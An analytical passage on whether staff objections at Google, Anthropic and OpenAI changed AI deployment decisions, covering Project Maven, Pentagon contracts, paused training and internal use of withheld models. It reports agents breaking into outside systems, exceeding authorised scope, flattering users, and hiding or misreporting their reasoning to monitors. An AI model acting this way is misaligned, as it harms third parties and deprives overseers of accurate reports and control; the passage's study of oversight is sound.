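A press report or an open letter is good evidence that someone objected and of the reasons they gave, but much weaker evidence of how many colleagues agree or why a manager acted. After Coxon resigned, the New York Times spoke to a dozen employees across several companies, a small fraction of the thousands who work there. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has gathered video testimonies, but people willing to speak on camera are even more unusual.

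Many others keep quiet because they have money at stake. Kokotajlo risked shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Coxon reportedly left before his shares had vested. When he resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list on the stock market within a year, so an employee who left or angered her managers in September 2026 might have given up far more than her salary.

Visas may also keep engineers from speaking out. A foreign engineer on an H-1B, the most common American work visa, normally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Articles about dissent rarely mention anyone's visa, so we can't count how many people this silences. Confidentiality affects everyone, and it also limits what the public hears. An employee may safely say that she is terrified, but not which test the model failed. Public dissent at AI companies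 therefore includes many estimates of the chance of disaster but few details about particular releases.

Fear of losing shares and selective news coverage distort the record in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people leave a developer in a year, 30 of them mainly because of a safety objection. If fear for their shares keeps 25 of the 30 quiet, the public hears from five critics and may think only 5% of those who left objected. But reporters have little incentive to cover the 70 who left for other reasons, so someone who follows the news may think that everyone who leaves does so in protest. A short anonymous exit survey, run by somebody outside the company, would correct both impressions.

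The record also leaves out most staff whose managers listened. It contains little about contractors, employees outside safety teams, or companies in China. Most well-known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have hired many people who worry about AI. A company with no public dissenters may have satisfied its staff, frightened them, or never hired anyone who would object.

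## AI deployment decisions that changed after staff objected

Employees can suffer for an objection that changes nothing, or change a decision without suffering at all. Google dropped a military contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff protested. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI withheld a model, while many of their employees were calling for caution. Such changes can have other causes, so four things are worth checking about each decision:

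- whether staff objected before the company changed course
- what reason the company gave
- what else could explain the change
- whether the change lasted

When staff object to nearly every decision, a reversal that follows an objection is weak evidence that the objection caused it. If staff object to 38 of a developer's 40 major decisions in a year, and the developer reverses five at random, there is a 76% chance that staff objected to all five. The company's stated reason is better evidence, but executives may prefer to credit a test result, because admitting that a petition worked encourages more petitions.

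### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Journalists revealed the contract the following March. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

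Staff clearly objected before Google decided not to renew the contract, and Greene more or less gave the protest as the reason. According to people at the meeting, she said the backlash had been bad for the company (Engadget, *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract*, 2018). Wakabayashi and Shane wrote that Google was "hoping to head off a rebellion by employees" (*Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, 2018).

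Google also faced bad press and a letter from more than 700 academics, so employees weren't solely responsible for its decision. But the journalists' sources presumably included employees, in which case dissent caused some of the publicity. Maven was also too valuable for the protest to have been just an excuse to drop it. Google executives had played it down as a $9 million contract, but The Intercept (2018) reported that they expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

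The protest changed Google's business more than the Pentagon's. Google worked on Maven for another nine months and made no promise to refuse other military AI contracts. Clubic's *Google face à une fronde interne sur l’usage militaire de son IA* reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company, then took over the work.

Google made a broader concession in June 2018, when it published its AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It kept the right to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. Fortune (2025) reported that Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the revised principles, cites the spread of AI and a global competition for leadership in it, and doesn't mention the dropped pledge.

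The revised principles commit Google to weighing whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Under the old pledge, it was enough for an employee to object that a project was a weapon. Now the employee has to persuade managers that the project's benefits don't substantially outweigh its risks.

### The protest that failed in 2026

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep the company's AI out of classified military work. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Charlie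 Bullock, a legal researcher, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

The signatories worried about oversight as well as weapons. Clubic's article explains that on a military network cut off from the internet, Google cannot see what users ask, what the model answers or what anyone does with the answers. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) quotes the employees as writing that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. That sentence would fit in an engineering society's code of ethics, but the employees appealed to the values on which Google was built rather than to a code.

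The 2018 protest may have worked partly because a larger share of employees signed and tech workers had more bargaining power than in 2026. Google's parent company grew from roughly 85,000 employees in early 2018 to about 190,000 by 2026, and the share who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.3%, or 0.5% after the list grew to around a thousand names. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) credited the "incredible bargaining power" of tech workers. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune in 2026 that layoffs had weakened this power, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A third of the 2026 signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

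Google also faced more pressure to accept, because OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for rejecting them. With only two protests to compare and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop the deal and has since left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes appeals to senior managers and a proposed framework that nobody evaluated. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had signed the letter and was especially worried about the independence of AI agents, resigned over the military contracts in October. The agreement remained in place after both had left.

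### Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons

Anthropic was supplying AI to the American military when it asked for a contract clause against mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" of commercial AI to be allowed, and in February 2026 it barred the company from Pentagon work, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

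Amodei gave a partly technical reason, writing that month that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. An engineer applying the "well-founded belief" test in clause 1.03 of the Software Engineering Code might have reached the same conclusion. But here the chief executive reached it, and the press describes his dispute as one with government officials, not with his staff. Anthropic's employees may have influenced him indirectly, since he would have risked losing some of them by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms. That is a guess, and the case is poor evidence that staff dissent changes deployment decisions.

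Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of what a whole company can achieve by refusing. If one engineer declines a task, her manager can give it to a colleague, but nobody else inside Anthropic could sign the contract in Amodei's place. The limit also lasted, and in September the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the Pentagon could still turn to another company, and OpenAI agreed to supply AI for classified work within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Anthropic's refusal therefore restricted the use of its own models but did not keep AI out of the classified networks.

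Some OpenAI employees then objected to their own company's deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and within days OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. Bullock told Fortune that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee some protection against such surveillance, but warned that unpublished clauses might undermine it. This is a rare case in which the terms of a deployment improved soon after staff objected. However, customers complained in the same week, and OpenAI could see how many were leaving.

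### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then postponed the feature, known as adult mode, to early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president for product policy, had opposed it because she doubted OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI had dismissed her in January, citing a male colleague's complaint of sex discrimination. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. In late March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved adult mode indefinitely.

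The public record doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister or whether her arguments contributed to its decision to drop the product. OpenAI could have dismissed her for unrelated reasons and still dropped the product partly because of her arguments, or dismissed her for objecting and dropped it for commercial reasons. She objected before the product was dropped, but OpenAI kept the plan for more than two months after she left, so her objection was probably not enough by itself to end it.

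OpenAI may have postponed the feature for several other reasons. It said that it wanted more research on the effects of sexual conversations with chatbots, and it was cutting side projects at the time. Its outside advisers on well-being had also opposed the feature. According to the Journal, OpenAI's age-checking software had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, which would have let in millions of minors on a service with tens of millions of teenage users. If that error rate decided the matter, OpenAI acted on a measurement after Beiermeister's warning about much the same problem had failed to stop the feature. The indefinite postponement also commits OpenAI to very little, since it can bring the feature back whenever its age checks improve.

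### The pauses of August and September 2026

The decisions of late summer 2026 related more closely to how much an agent may do unwatched, which is the subject of the approval prompts. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. The table shows what followed.

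| Decision | Earlier objections | The company's reason | Other possible causes | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses part of its training (August) | Two employees had warned about weak monitoring months before | Stronger controls after the break-in | Publicity, and signs that the next model was unusually good at hacking | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
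| Anthropic stops outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training (August) | General calls for caution | Its own incidents | OpenAI's example, publicity | Several weeks for the training |
| Both companies promise to admit outside evaluators (September) | The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, Coxon's resignation | Capabilities are improving faster than safety | The July incidents, interest from Congress | Agreements followed in the autumn, with narrower access at OpenAI than Altman had promised |
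| OpenAI pauses its most capable models again (September) | Continuing calls for a pause | Agents had again got past restrictions | Press reports about earlier incidents | No end date announced |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | None reported about this model in particular | Poor results in safety tests | The summer's incidents, the risk of another scandal | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |

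The details of the August pauses come from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies would rather seem to have paused out of caution than under pressure, so their silence about staff pressure doesn't show that there was none.

The break-in at an outside company looks like the main cause of OpenAI's first pause. Before it, executives had reportedly put speed ahead of the two employees' warnings about monitoring. Afterward, OpenAI stopped part of its training and built better monitors, although the employees' argument had not changed much. The earlier warnings may have helped in a smaller way, because OpenAI already had people who could explain what was missing.

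No law obviously forced these pauses. California's SB 53 makes large developers manage catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to stop training after an incident. Six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, too late for it to explain any of the decisions in the table, although they may have known it was coming. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable.

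### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter and the evaluators

Staff pressure probably had more influence on the promises about outside evaluators. The title of Amodei's 12 September essay used almost the same phrase as the employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In the days between Coxon's resignation and that essay, workers urged top executives to pause development, according to six of the people interviewed for the New York Times article in The Irish Times. Altman told a staff meeting the same week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which he presumably thought his employees wanted to hear.

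Some leaders were moving in this direction before Coxon resigned. On 6 September, two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for "extreme caution" and voluntary slowdowns, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He and Amodei had also seen the July incidents firsthand. The letter and the resignation may have affected when and how publicly they spoke more than what they believed.

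Commercial considerations mostly favoured carrying on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, worried that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and had Chinese competitors close behind, so business interests are less likely to explain the promises. But admitting evaluators harms a company's business far less than slowing down does, and although Amodei had called for slower progress, the two companies' immediate commitment was to admit evaluators.

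### Why OpenAI shelved a model

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No published account describes employees demanding this. Yet employees design such tests, run them and report the results, so the decision still depended on their work. Testers who report a failure can influence a release without dissenting, because the company asked for the result.

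In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's model even though some expert testers felt it behaved a little strangely, because its scores were good and users in a trial liked it. The model flattered people absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote in a post quoted by NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*. It said that in future it would let testers' impressions block a launch even when the scores were good.

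The testers in 2025, like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, could say that something was wrong but could not quantify it. In 2026 OpenAI had measurements, but it had also just had a summer of embarrassing incidents, and either could explain why it held the model back. An engineer who wants to stop a release would still be wise to turn her worry into a test that the model can fail, and to get managers to agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the result.

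### Employees who think unreleased models are too dangerous

By late November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that their companies' newest models could ever be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale and were struggling to control them in tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

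Some of these people thought that researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or to keep the strongest ones for internal use. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In these replies, neither company disputed the sources' central claim that the companies find their newest models hard to control.

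Two dozen sources is a large number for a news story, but these companies have thousands of employees. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees are unnamed, so readers can't tell how many of them had worked directly with the models. Greg Casar, the congressman who had written to OpenAI about its dismissals, said the public should hear from these employees directly. Until that happens, the article is good evidence of a serious debate but weak evidence of which side most staff are on.

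### When a withheld model stays in use

A developer that cancels a public release has good reasons to keep using the model internally. A strong model speeds up its programmers and researchers, and cancelling the release frees computing power that customers would have used. So when OpenAI dropped a planned release, people couldn't tell from the news what its staff could still do with the model. OpenAI's September pause went further, and the company said it covered "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running the model.

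Keeping an agent from customers can leave most of the bad sessions in place if staff still use it. Suppose the company in the approval-prompt example withholds its agent from customers, who would have run 10,000 sessions a day, but lets 3,000 of its own technical staff run ten sessions each per day. If 3% of sessions go badly in both groups, the decision prevents 300 bad sessions a day and leaves 900. Those 900 may also be more dangerous, because an agent inside an AI developer may have access to the weights of other models and the software that trains them.

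*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the next model's training data. Customers might then receive a successor with a hidden flaw, even though they never used the model that caused it. The harm can also be more direct, as in the July break-in, when unreleased agents damaged an outside company.

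Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from signing up for it and lets the developer record every session and change permissions overnight. As a middle course, the developer can offer outsiders limited products built on the model for business, science or mathematics. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers think internal testing and use are risky too.

Internal use also removes most of the people who might notice a problem, since customers, journalists and independent researchers can't examine the model. Employees then have to catch more of the problems themselves, often without being free to discuss what they find. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how long their agents run without human direction, what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and which internal uses they forbid. The more sensitive details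 would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Such checks can work. For example, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. A limit on training would affect internal models as well as released ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he set no figure or starting date. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame explains that companies measure perplexity on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the score. A developer could therefore stay under the limit while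 its agents became considerably better at hacking.

### Whether the codes reach internal use

The professional codes apply unevenly inside a company, and their duties to report danger apply most broadly. Clause 1.04 of the Software Engineering Code makes no exception for software that only colleagues use or that is still being tested. An engineer who saw agents escape a test environment would have to report it even if the company never planned to release them. NSPE's rule would apply only after someone had overruled her.

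The rules about approving or deploying a system fit less well. Clause 1.03 forbids engineers to approve unsafe software, which could include an internal tool, but they can withhold approval only when someone asks for it. Companies usually have a procedure for launching a product, but a team that starts using a new model may have none. ACM's clause 2.5, on systems with unpredictable risks, is about deployment. Giving an agent to 3,000 colleagues is deployment in any ordinary sense, but a training run is harder to describe that way, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing.

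The law may help an engineer more here than her code of ethics does. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models and to send the state quarterly summaries of these assessments. The act doesn't specify what the summaries must say about the models or how staff use them. But it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who knows that a summary contains one has a violation to report.

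Suppose the manager in the approval-prompt example gives in and keeps the prompts on for customers. The following week he turns them off for the company's own programmers without asking the engineer for approval, since nothing is being released. She can still report the danger, but she has lost her best chance to stop it. To get that chance back, she would need a company rule requiring the same approval to widen an agent's permissions for colleagues as for customers.
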